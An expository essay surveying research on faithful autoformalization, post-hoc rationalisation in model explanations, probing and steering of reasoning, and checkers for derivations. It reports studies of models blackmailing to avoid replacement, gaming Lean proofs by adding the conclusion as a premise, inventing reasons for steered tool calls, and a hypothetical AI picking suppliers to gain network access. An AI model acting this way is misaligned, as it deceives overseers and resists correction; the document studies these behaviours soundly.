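Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test a translation into logic by translating it back. By "faithful" they mean that a formula keeps the meaning of the text, not that an explanation reflects a computation. A model turns a rule into a formula, turns the formula back into English without seeing the original rule, and turns that English into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model looks for the earliest translation step that went wrong and repairs it, for up to three rounds.

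They applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. With Claude Opus 4.6, the two formulas initially matched for 44.7% of the traffic rules and 62.3% of the wildlife rules. Repairs raised these figures to 85.3% and 85.7%. GPT-5.2 started higher, at 61.3% and 67.1%, but reached only 82.7% and 78.9% after repairs, because it nearly always identified the first translation as the faulty one, which the instructions had told it to examine first. When Claude did the diagnosis instead, GPT-5.2's results rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

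A match between the two formulas doesn't prove that the first is right, because the solver never compares either one with the original rule. Suppose a model translates R1 but leaves out the condition about defaults. A lender using that formula would approve anyone with an income of at least 40,000, including people who defaulted last month. An accurate translation back into English also leaves out the condition, and so does the second formula, so the two formulas match. Someone who compared the new English version with the original R1 would see the mistake at once.

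Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to make this comparison. It found a contradiction or no clear relation for about 16% of the rules that had passed, and such cases were 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among the rules that had failed. One of the researchers also read 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. Of these, 13 of the 14 that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed captured the rule fully, and the other four had minor errors. If this pattern is typical, a system that withheld every rule that failed would mostly withhold good translations.

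### A translator that contains no language model

A better test would compare the formula with the original sentence, without relying on another language model. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a large grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. A program analyses the sentence with this grammar and converts each possible reading into a formula. Z3 then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them.

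English is ambiguous, so the program needs to consider several readings. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read. FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either meaning. It rejects a formula only after it has tried every reading it can handle, and abstains if the search is incomplete.

Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on correct formulas and on copies with a single change, such as a removed negation or a reversed implication. On three datasets with almost 65,000 formulas in total, FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every altered one. A round-trip check accepted 90% of the correct formulas on ProofWriter but rejected only 22% of the altered ones. On PrOntoQA, another set of logic puzzles, it accepted 94% of the correct formulas and rejected 16% of the altered ones. This would be expected because the round-trip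 check uses only the formula, and it can reproduce an altered formula as easily as a correct one.

These comparisons somewhat favor FOL-Proof because the competing methods used small language models, with about four to seven billion parameters. The puzzles are also in simple, regular English, and the researchers had prepared conversion rules for each dataset with a language model's help. Even so, FOL-Proof abstained on 22% of the correct ProofWriter formulas in a preliminary test. For the later experiment with altered formulas, Clark and Katz chose the ones it had accepted. FOL-Proof's logic also has no arithmetic, so it couldn't compare an income with R1's threshold.

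FOL-Proof can accept a formula that matches a reading the grammar allows but nobody intends. For example, it accepted formulas that took "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P. This accounted for 5 of its 10 disagreements with the reference answers on the researchers' own set of long sentences, and a similar problem caused all 42 disagreements on PrOntoQA.

Clark and Katz also used FOL-Proof to decide when a reasoning program should answer. The program answered a question only if every premise and the question itself had a certified translation. It made no mistakes in about 23,600 answers, but answered only 25.5% of the questions on ProofWriter, 56.7% on PrOntoQA and 70.2% on RuleTaker, a third question set. Without certification, the same approach answered 76.5% of all ProofWriter questions correctly, and about 15% of the answers it gave were wrong.

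### Proofs with declared assumptions

The translation problem doesn't arise for computer programs, because programming languages already have exact definitions. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked models to prove that a program and a rewritten version of it always give the same result. The model divides the two programs into matching parts and states what must be true before and after each pair runs. A checker then tests whether each claim holds and whether the claims together form a proof. If the model can't prove a claim, it can list it as an explicit assumption.

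In one example, a program that draws a row of pixels is compared with a faster version. The original resets two variables, x and y, after each pixel, while the faster version resets them before starting the next. Asked for an ordinary explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered that the programs are equivalent, but it also claimed that x and y always agree between pixels. In one run, x is 0 between pixels in the original and 5 in the faster version. When Opus had to write a checkable proof, it first proved only the opening lines and assumed the claim about the main loop, which makes up 80% of the code. Asked to prove that claim too, it described the state between pixels correctly, and after one more round the proof had no remaining assumptions.

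Wang and colleagues tested five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs. The checker accepted 56.4% of the models' proofs without feedback and 80% with feedback. Accepted proofs differed in how much of the argument the model supplied. On the 146 tasks where both GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna produced accepted proofs, assumptions covered 6.6% of the code in Sol's proofs and 76.6% in Luna's. The assumptions were true, since the checker accepts a proof only after a solver has confirmed them, but Luna relied on the solver for most of the argument.

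When checking assumptions, the models accepted 27 of 411 claims that the solver had shown to be false. VeriCoT relies on the same kind of model judgement for its premises, where no solver can correct it.

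## Justifications composed after the answer

VeriCoT and Amazon's service test whether written reasoning is sound, but they don't test whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer. Similarly, in the lender's second system, R1 can be a good reason for A's loan even if the network proposed the loan because of A's postcode.

### Rationalisations, errors, lies and honest hindsight

A post-hoc rationalisation meets three conditions. The system reached the answer before it composed the justification. It chose the justification because it supports that answer, whether or not it matches how the system reached it. And the system, or whoever runs it, presents the justification as the reason for the answer. Writing to A that "your application meets R1, and we release only answers that meet a rule" does not meet the third condition. Writing "our system chose to approve you because you earn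 52,000" does, and is a rationalisation if the system based its decision on the postcode.

A rationalisation differs from both an error and a lie. The program that compared incomes alphabetically reached its answer by the steps it reported, but one of them was wrong. A liar knows the real reason and hides it, while someone who rationalises may believe the reason they give. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

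An explanation given after the answer can still be honest. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver who says the engine died because they forgot to press the clutch pedal. This is true, although it leaves out nearly all of the mechanics. The piece defends methods that explain a recruitment algorithm by predicting how it would have judged a slightly different application. If showing good Spanish would have got someone the job, then their lack of Spanish explains the rejection, even though nobody traced the algorithm's steps. Such a method can make mistakes, but it isn't rationalisation, because its purpose is to find a reason that matches the algorithm's behaviour.

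### Two tests, and what they miss

In a *reason test*, the tester changes or removes the stated reason and checks whether the answer changes. If A's letter cites an income of 52,000, the lender can rerun the application with 30,000. In a *cause test*, the tester changes another factor that may have been responsible, such as the postcode. If the answer changes, the tester checks whether the stated reason mentions that factor.

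A rationalisation can pass the reason test. With an income of 30,000, A no longer satisfies R1, so the lender's second system withholds the approval, and income seems to have been decisive. But the network may still propose approval at 30,000 because of the postcode. The tester has to look at the network's proposal before the search program runs to find this out. Every system that withholds unjustified answers has this problem, because withholding them makes the released answer depend on the stated reason.

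The cause test would catch the lender, because changing the postcode changes the network's proposal and A's letter doesn't mention postcodes. However, the tester has to suspect the postcode first. A network that uses some unnamed combination of 40 features could pass every cause test anyone thinks of running.

Written reasoning is harder to test than an input such as income, because a model may write a deleted sentence again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by generating many continuations from the point of the deletion and keeping those in which the idea never returned. They also inserted sentences, such as ones expressing doubt about a plan. Sentences written by hand or copied from another model had little effect on the model's decision, but sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had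 much larger effects. A reason can therefore look irrelevant merely because the tester inserted a sentence that the model had not generated itself.

### Abductive explanations

An *abductive explanation* is a hard case for the definition, because a program computes it after the decision and yet can prove that it is true of the model. It is a set of features whose values in the given input guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take, and no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

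Suppose the lender replaces its network with a simple score. An applicant gets three points each for a clean record, an income of at least 40,000 and a home in a favoured postcode. Six points are enough for approval.

| Applicant | Clean record | Income of 40,000 | Favoured postcode | Points | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 9 | record and income; record and postcode; income and postcode |
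| A's neighbour | yes | yes | no | 6 | record and income |
| B, if B lives near A | yes | no | yes | 6 | record and postcode |

A has three valid explanations, and which one A sees depends on the order in which the lender tests the features. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, start with all the features and try to drop them one at a time. After each attempt, they compute the worst case, in which every dropped feature takes its least favourable value, and restore the feature if the output could change. If the lender tries the postcode first, it can be dropped, and A's letter cites the record and the income. If the lender tries the record first, the letter cites the income and the postcode.

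A lender that wants to avoid mentioning postcodes can therefore always try to drop them first. A's letter would still be true, because anyone with that record and that income gets a loan. It would be false to add that the postcode played no part, since the program did count those three points. The lender can't leave the postcode out for B, whose only valid explanation includes it. The guarantee means that the lender must disclose the postcode whenever an approval depends on it. R1 doesn't give this protection in the lender's second system, because it describes the rule base and not the network.

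An abductive explanation is thus post hoc, but it becomes a rationalisation only if somebody presents it as the steps the program took. A's case also shows a second weakness of the reason test. If A's income were lowered to 30,000, A would still have six points and the answer would stay the same, so the test would wrongly count income as irrelevant. When several reasons are each enough, a better test is to hold the stated reason fixed and vary everything else.

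The guarantee holds only for the range of inputs it covers. Cavalcante and Rocha's classifier labels documents in a network, such as articles that cite each other, by the words in them and in their neighbours. The worst case they consider allows words to be removed but not added. They also train decision trees on the explanations to obtain general rules. These rules only approximate the classifier, so Cavalcante and Rocha have to measure how often the two agree.

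Computing such explanations can also be slow. Fernandes and Rocha note that it is quick for linear scores like the lender's but NP-hard for many other kinds of model, which means no known method is fast in every case. They call an explanation faithful if it guarantees the model's output, whether or not it describes the steps of the computation. In their tests, a popular alternative that samples variations of the input gave shorter explanations but without this guarantee. Exact computation is infeasible for a large language model, so researchers rely on experiments.

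### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The best-known experiments introduce something meant to influence a model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, or added a remark that suggested a particular answer. The models shifted towards these answers, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the remark.

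Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

These low rates do not hold for every model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that invited models to agree with somebody's opinion. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic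 puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Part of the variation comes from how acknowledgement is measured. According to Young, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

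When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, that doesn't show the model chose the answer before reasoning. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a 14-billion-parameter model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each question, they picked reasoning that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. The more sentences they supplied, the more often the model reached the suggested answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, also appeared 30% less in reasoning produced with the hint.

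The hint seems to have influenced the answer through the reasoning, by affecting which facts the model recalled and whether it went back to check. Such reasoning leaves out the hint's influence but still helps to produce the answer, so it doesn't meet the first condition for a post-hoc rationalisation. A derivation based on it would list steps that affected the answer but omit why the model took them.

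### Whether the answer comes first

Researchers have three main ways to look for an answer that exists before the reasoning ends. They can cut the reasoning short and make the model answer. They can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Or they can *steer* the model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations and see whether the answer changes.

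In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed probes at the last point before the reasoning starts, using five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on anachronisms, social norms and sports, but only from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy the most.

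A high score does not prove that the model has already settled on an answer. Anyone can predict that a pupil will answer 12 to 7 + 5, even if the pupil still has to count on their fingers. Cox and colleagues therefore also replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms, so those early answers were hardly fixed.

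When asked about a sentence on Lionel Messi and sport, one model normally gave a true premise and the right answer. When steered with the "yes" pattern, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer. In other cases the steered model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A checker would have caught that error, but it would have accepted the step from the false premise about Messi. The pattern was still being added while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced that answer directly. Steering had little effect in the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried.

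It did work in a study of a different decision, whether to call a software tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this decision in two reasoning models with about four and nine billion parameters. On two benchmarks, the best probes scored above 0.9 before the first word of reasoning. At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, while steering with a pattern taken from an unrelated task flipped none.

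In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was for volume, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". On one benchmark, two language-model judges agreed about 58 cases in which steering had made the smaller model call a tool. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts or wishes to support the call, and in the other five it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. Esakkiraja and colleagues show that a model can write reasons for a decision imposed on it, but this doesn't establish how often models do so without such intervention.

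The answer tends to be settled earlier in the reasoning when the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes and forced answers with a second language model, which judged from the reasoning so far whether it had reached an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, a broad test that mostly needs recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before the second model could detect one in the text. In 215 of 522 responses by R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

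On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the reader both started near chance. For R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that the reasoning was producing the answer. For GPT-OSS, a noticeable gap remained. R1 also showed signs of second thoughts, such as backtracking, less than half as often per step in its confident MMLU responses as in the others, so these signs were not purely performative.

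Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models give an answer after every sentence they wrote. A four-billion-parameter model changed its answer at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average.

Even when reasoning clearly helps, much of it may come too late to affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) left out every question that a model got right without reasoning. On the rest, the model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. One model reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and another after 43% to 68%, depending on the task. The researchers then altered some of the numbers in the second model's solutions to competition problems.

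| Numbers altered | Answer survives, changes before the jump | Answer survives, changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the text after the jump has little or no influence. This fits the first row better than the second, where altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. Still, the earlier text clearly matters more. A derivation built from the whole text would mix steps that produced the answer with steps that came after it, and a reader couldn't reliably tell them apart from the wording.

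Early readouts of a model's answer can also mislead. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model whose activations pointed to one answer while its written calculation reached another. The paper warns that on mathematical problems its method may detect commitment to a particular answer word rather than knowledge of the solution.

### Asking the model afterwards

A user can ask a model to explain an answer it has already given. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reply is just another output. If the model can't draw on the parameters and activations behind its first answer, it can't report them in its reply. That condition is doubtful, because a model that continues a conversation processes the earlier text again and can use much of the same internal information. Sarkar thinks such replies are still useful as arguments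 to weigh, provided that the system doesn't present them as explanations of itself.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted the cause of a model's answer, so they knew what it was. They asked for lists on which a certain name almost always appears, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a reason to avoid that name into the model's own reasoning. Some reasons were absurd ("I hate human") and some were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. They then asked the model why the name was missing.

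| Model | Name still listed, absurd reason | Name still listed, mild reason | Planted reason admitted, absurd | Planted reason admitted, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, the name appeared more than 99% of the time, so the planted reason had a large effect on the answer. The explanations that followed mostly gave other reasons, such as a wish to cover more fields, and these were full rationalisations. The true rates of admission may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because Hao and colleagues report one follow-up question for every altered response, apparently including those that had kept the name.

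The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from a test of prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint experiments only look for failures, and will find fewer of them as models stop falling for hints. They asked instead whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The gain is

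(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This counts against Sarkar's view that a model explaining itself has no special access to what it explains.

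However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle was a good reason not to swerve, so a checker would have accepted a derivation from it, even though it was not the model's reason.

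### Explanations made separately on purpose

Some designers have deliberately separated explanation from computation. Wick and Thompson (1992) argued in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* that a record of the rules a program fired may help its programmers but is often a poor explanation for its users. They pointed out that human experts also tend to reconstruct a clearer line of reasoning when they explain a conclusion. Their program REX took an expert system's conclusion and constructed a new argument for it from a separate body of knowledge. Such an argument can teach a user why the conclusion is sensible, and it becomes a rationalisation only if the user mistakes it for how the program reached the conclusion.

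*STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model partly on reasoning it wrote after being shown the answer. The model first writes reasoning for each question, and the researchers keep the reasoning that reaches the right answer. For the questions it gets wrong, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then train the model on all of this reasoning as if it had never seen the answers. Adding the reasoning written after seeing the answer raised accuracy on a test of common-sense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%.

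The trained model still writes its reasoning before its answer to a new question, so the method doesn't make every later explanation a rationalisation. But an argument with a bad step or an invented premise stays in the training data if its final answer is correct, and the model learns to write more arguments like it.

### When the cause matters

One view is that a justification only has to give good reasons, even if they didn't produce the answer. A judge may reach a verdict by instinct and write the opinion afterwards, but a judge who can't find support in the law has to change the verdict. The duty to justify therefore constrains the verdict, whatever the instinct came from. The opposing view is that people are entitled to the real reason, because a good reason that played no part in the verdict is little help in predicting how the same judge will treat the next defendant.

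The first view is clearly right in mathematics, since a valid AI-written proof establishes its theorem however the model found it. Sarkar similarly argues that someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a language model needs to know what the formula does but hardly needs to know how the model produced it.

In hiring, a justification can follow validly from a rule and still be a pretext. Suppose a manager who doesn't want to employ a woman rejects a female applicant, citing a rule that the job requires two years' experience. The rule exists and she has only one year, but the manager has interviewed three men with one year. The stated reason is also misleading, since another year of experience would not get her the job. Her file alone would not reveal the pretext. Comparing it with the men's files would, because the comparison uses real cases to test whether her lack of experience caused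 the rejection.

Language models can do something similar without any manager's intent. Macar and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They changed only the name on each CV, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Reasoning in such tests almost never mentions ethnicity or sex. But the name affected which considerations the model raised, and some of these, such as the remark that a candidate was overqualified, strongly affected the decision. Each remark might be fair comment on the CV, but the name unfairly influenced whether the model made it.

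The third case is an AI system that may have an aim it does not disclose. Suppose a company lets an AI system choose suppliers, and 20 suppliers satisfy all the purchasing rules. The system always picks the one whose software gives the system wider access to the company's network. Each purchase comes with a valid derivation from the rules, which may be enough for any single purchase. But if the company wants to know what the system will do with the access, it needs the real reason for the choices.

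Reading a model's reasoning for suspicious motives may not show why it acted as it did. Macar and colleagues studied four models in a fictional scenario in which an AI system facing replacement can blackmail an employee. The models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers generated new reasoning in which this idea never appeared, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences that worked out a plan had a larger effect. If a developer trained a model to stop writing about survival, it might therefore blackmail just as often but with less warning.

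How much the cause of an answer matters depends largely on how much choice the rules leave. If a tax statute allows only one amount, a hidden motive can't change a correct bill, but if 20 suppliers are acceptable, it can determine which one is chosen. A system that may withhold answers always has at least one choice, whether to propose the permitted answer, and the postcode hurt A's neighbour by affecting that choice.

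## How an unsupported answer can still get a valid derivation

The lender requires a derivation so that its network can't approve or decline people for reasons outside the rules. This works only if answers that the rules don't support have no valid derivation. If a search program can find one valid derivation for "approve" and another for "decline", the network can choose either answer as freely as it would without the rules.

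### Two derivations for applicant C

C's income and clean record satisfy R1, and C's high debts satisfy R3. Whichever answer the network proposes, the search program finds a rule for it, and the checker accepts the derivation. Two people with C's finances could therefore get opposite letters because they live in different postcodes, and an auditor would find no error in either letter.

A more powerful logic makes this worse, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. If the lender defines "decline" as "not approve" and gives its rules to a standard theorem prover, the prover can use C's file to derive that C is 200 years old.

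One remedy is to rank R3 above R1, so that the lender declines C. But a derivation of "approve" must then also show that no higher-ranked rule applies, so checking only R1's two conditions is no longer enough.

The lender could instead write the exception into R1, which would then approve people who earn at least 40,000, have not defaulted in five years and spend at most 45% of their income on debts. The derivation of every approval would then include the debt test, and a simple checker could confirm this. But the lender would have to add each new ground for declining to every approval rule that it should override. Ten approval rules and ten grounds for declining could require 100 exceptions.

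With a conflict check, the rule writers don't have to decide which rule takes priority. Before releasing an answer, the program searches for a derivation of the opposite answer and withholds both if it finds one. C then gets no answer, and a loan officer has to choose between the rules.

With any of these remedies, the system can release at most one answer for each applicant. The network can still propose the wrong answer, but the system withholds it unless the rules and facts themselves support it.

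### Twenty rules that might fit

Many systems have far more than three rules, and nobody has removed every conflict. Suppose each rule has a 10% chance of fitting a given wrong answer, meaning that its conditions hold and its conclusion is that answer. If the rules are independent, the chance that none of 20 rules fits is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one fits is about 88%.

*Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL*, a blog post about training models to write explanations, uses Bayes' rule to show why this matters. For an input x, an answer y and an explanation e,

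P(y | x, e) = P(y | x) × P(e | x, y) / P(e | x).

If the explanation is equally likely whatever the right answer is, the fraction equals 1 and the explanation is not evidence. The same is true of the fact that a system found a derivation. Suppose the lender's network gives the right answer for 80% of applicants, and 95% of those answers have a derivation.

| Rules | Chance that at least one fits a wrong answer | Accuracy of released answers |
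|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 41% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 88% | 81.2% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 79.3% |

With 20 rules, the requirement raises accuracy by only about one percentage point. With 50, accuracy falls below the original 80%, because the rules now justify wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. (The table keeps the 95% fixed for simplicity. In practice a single rule would justify few of the right answers.)

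Real rules share conditions, so treating them as independent is a simplification. Suppose all 20 rules require a clean record, half of the applicants who got wrong answers have one, and each rule fits 20% of those, independently of the others. Each rule still fits 10% of wrong answers overall, but the chance that at least one fits is now about 49%. If all 20 rules had identical conditions, it would be 10%. But people often add a rule to cover cases the existing ones miss, which raises the chance that at least one fits. Ten rules that each fit a different tenth of the wrong answers would together justify all of them.

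A program that may add premises effectively has a much larger rule base, since each premise it can generate gives it another chance to derive the proposed answer. VeriCoT effectively enlarges its rule base this way when it searches for premises that make a step follow.

### Premises that a model writes itself

The lender wrote its rules before C applied, but a language model that translates a problem into logic writes the premises itself, and it may already have an answer when it does. The checker then has no independent copy of the premises to compare them with.

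A small error can make a statement provable. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. The theorem says there is a point x such that f(x) is at least f(y) for every point y. The second version omits the requirement that the set is not empty, so it is false and cannot be proved. The third reverses the order and says that for every y there is an x such that f(x) is at least f(y). This is true of any function, because x can be y itself. A prover proves it at once, and nothing in Lean's output distinguishes this proof from a proof of the real theorem.

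A translator can also correct a bad argument while translating it for the checker. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). When a step failed to compile, the system revised its translation until it compiled, and this often corrected the student's mistake too, although the model was instructed to preserve mistakes.

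*FaithformBench* (2026) tests whether translators keep valid arguments valid and invalid ones invalid. It checks each translation by looking for values that make the premises true and the conclusion false. Passing does not prove that a translation is accurate, as the benchmark's description notes. A translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid argument and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would meet both conditions.

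Even if the model translates the theorem correctly, Lean may accept a proof unrelated to the original argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) gives an example from Euclid, who proved that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. Lean accepts a proof that compares the triangle with its mirror image and uses none of Euclid's steps. A student could submit a hopeless argument for this theorem and get back a valid proof.

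### Asking for proofs of both sides

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 exploit this freedom when they can't find an honest proof. It uses 303 logic problems in English, 203 of them from FOLIO. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion. The model translates them into Lean, tries to prove the conclusion or its negation, and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain". The paper calls a translation error *formalization gaming* if it allows a proof that an accurate translation would not, whatever the model intended.

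In the one-pass design, the model writes the premises, the theorem and the proof together. The researchers first let it choose its answer freely. They then asked it to prove the conclusion in one run and the negation in another, and allowed it to report failure. A third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the worked example in which a model reports failure. If the premises are consistent, accurate translations can support at most one of the two proofs.

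GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 usually gave up. When they could choose freely, they answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. Each model proved both sides of only 7 to 11 FOLIO problems in at least one of three runs. Most of these problems were faulty. One, for example, had contradictory premises about whether James works in the lab. After Kim and colleagues excluded such problems, zero to four remained for each combination of model and prompt. On the other dataset, 33 of the proofs in the wrong direction came from flipped negations or ambiguous questions, and 27 came from inaccurate translations.

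A language-model judge also examined 124 wrong answers from the one-pass design and rated the translations accurate in 95. But a valid proof from accurate translations can't reach a conclusion that the premises don't support, so these 95 errors probably reflect faulty labels, ambiguous wording or mistakes by the judge. Inaccurate translations made up 35% of the errors with the hint (17 of 49) and 16% without it (12 of 75). The hint may therefore have encouraged some gaming, though the numbers are small.

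Kim and colleagues report finding no systematic gaming in one-pass generation, but their judge could miss it. When they checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found six subtle errors it had missed. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge accepted this.

### What happened when the premises were locked

An obvious safeguard is to finish the translation before starting the proof. In the two-stage design, the model first translated the premises and the conclusion and left the proof blank. It then received this translation and the original English, and had to fill in the proof without changing anything else.

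GPT-5 added premises in 107 cases. Kim and colleagues excluded two that involved faulty problems and analysed the other 105.

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| A statement that produced a contradiction | 12 |
| Other inaccurate changes | 2 |
| An addition that the judge accepted | 2 |

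Lean accepts a proof that assumes its own conclusion, but such a proof gives no reason to believe the conclusion. GPT-5 seems to have added premises as a last resort. On problems where it added premises in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 attempts in the runs with additions and 1.31 in those without. The added premises were easy to find because a program could compare the premises before and after the second stage.

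DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked premises. Its errors came in the first stage, where this comparison can't reveal them. In one problem, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs the rule that medals won at the place where an event is held count as medals won at that event. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about Tokyo, found no proof, and added the conclusion as a premise, but then answered "uncertain", apparently because it had identified the proof as illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but still used it and answered "true".

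That answer happens to be right, but the same shortcut would let a model turn "B pays the rent on time" into "B has steady work", and every later check would pass. The two-stage design also made the definite answers less reliable. On FOLIO, 94% of GPT-5's definite answers were right in the free one-pass version, compared with about 71% in the two-stage design. Both models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

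### Training a writer against a checker

Another approach is to train the checker on deliberate attempts to justify wrong answers. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, judges whether they are correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines two properties the pair should have. *Completeness* means that the prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. *Soundness* means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. A justification requirement has no effect without soundness, because a verifier that accepts everything can still meet the completeness condition.

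Neural networks cannot achieve perfect soundness, so Kirchner and colleagues tried to approximate it on primary-school mathematics problems. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct, convincing solutions and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect, convincing ones. They added the sneaky prover's solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

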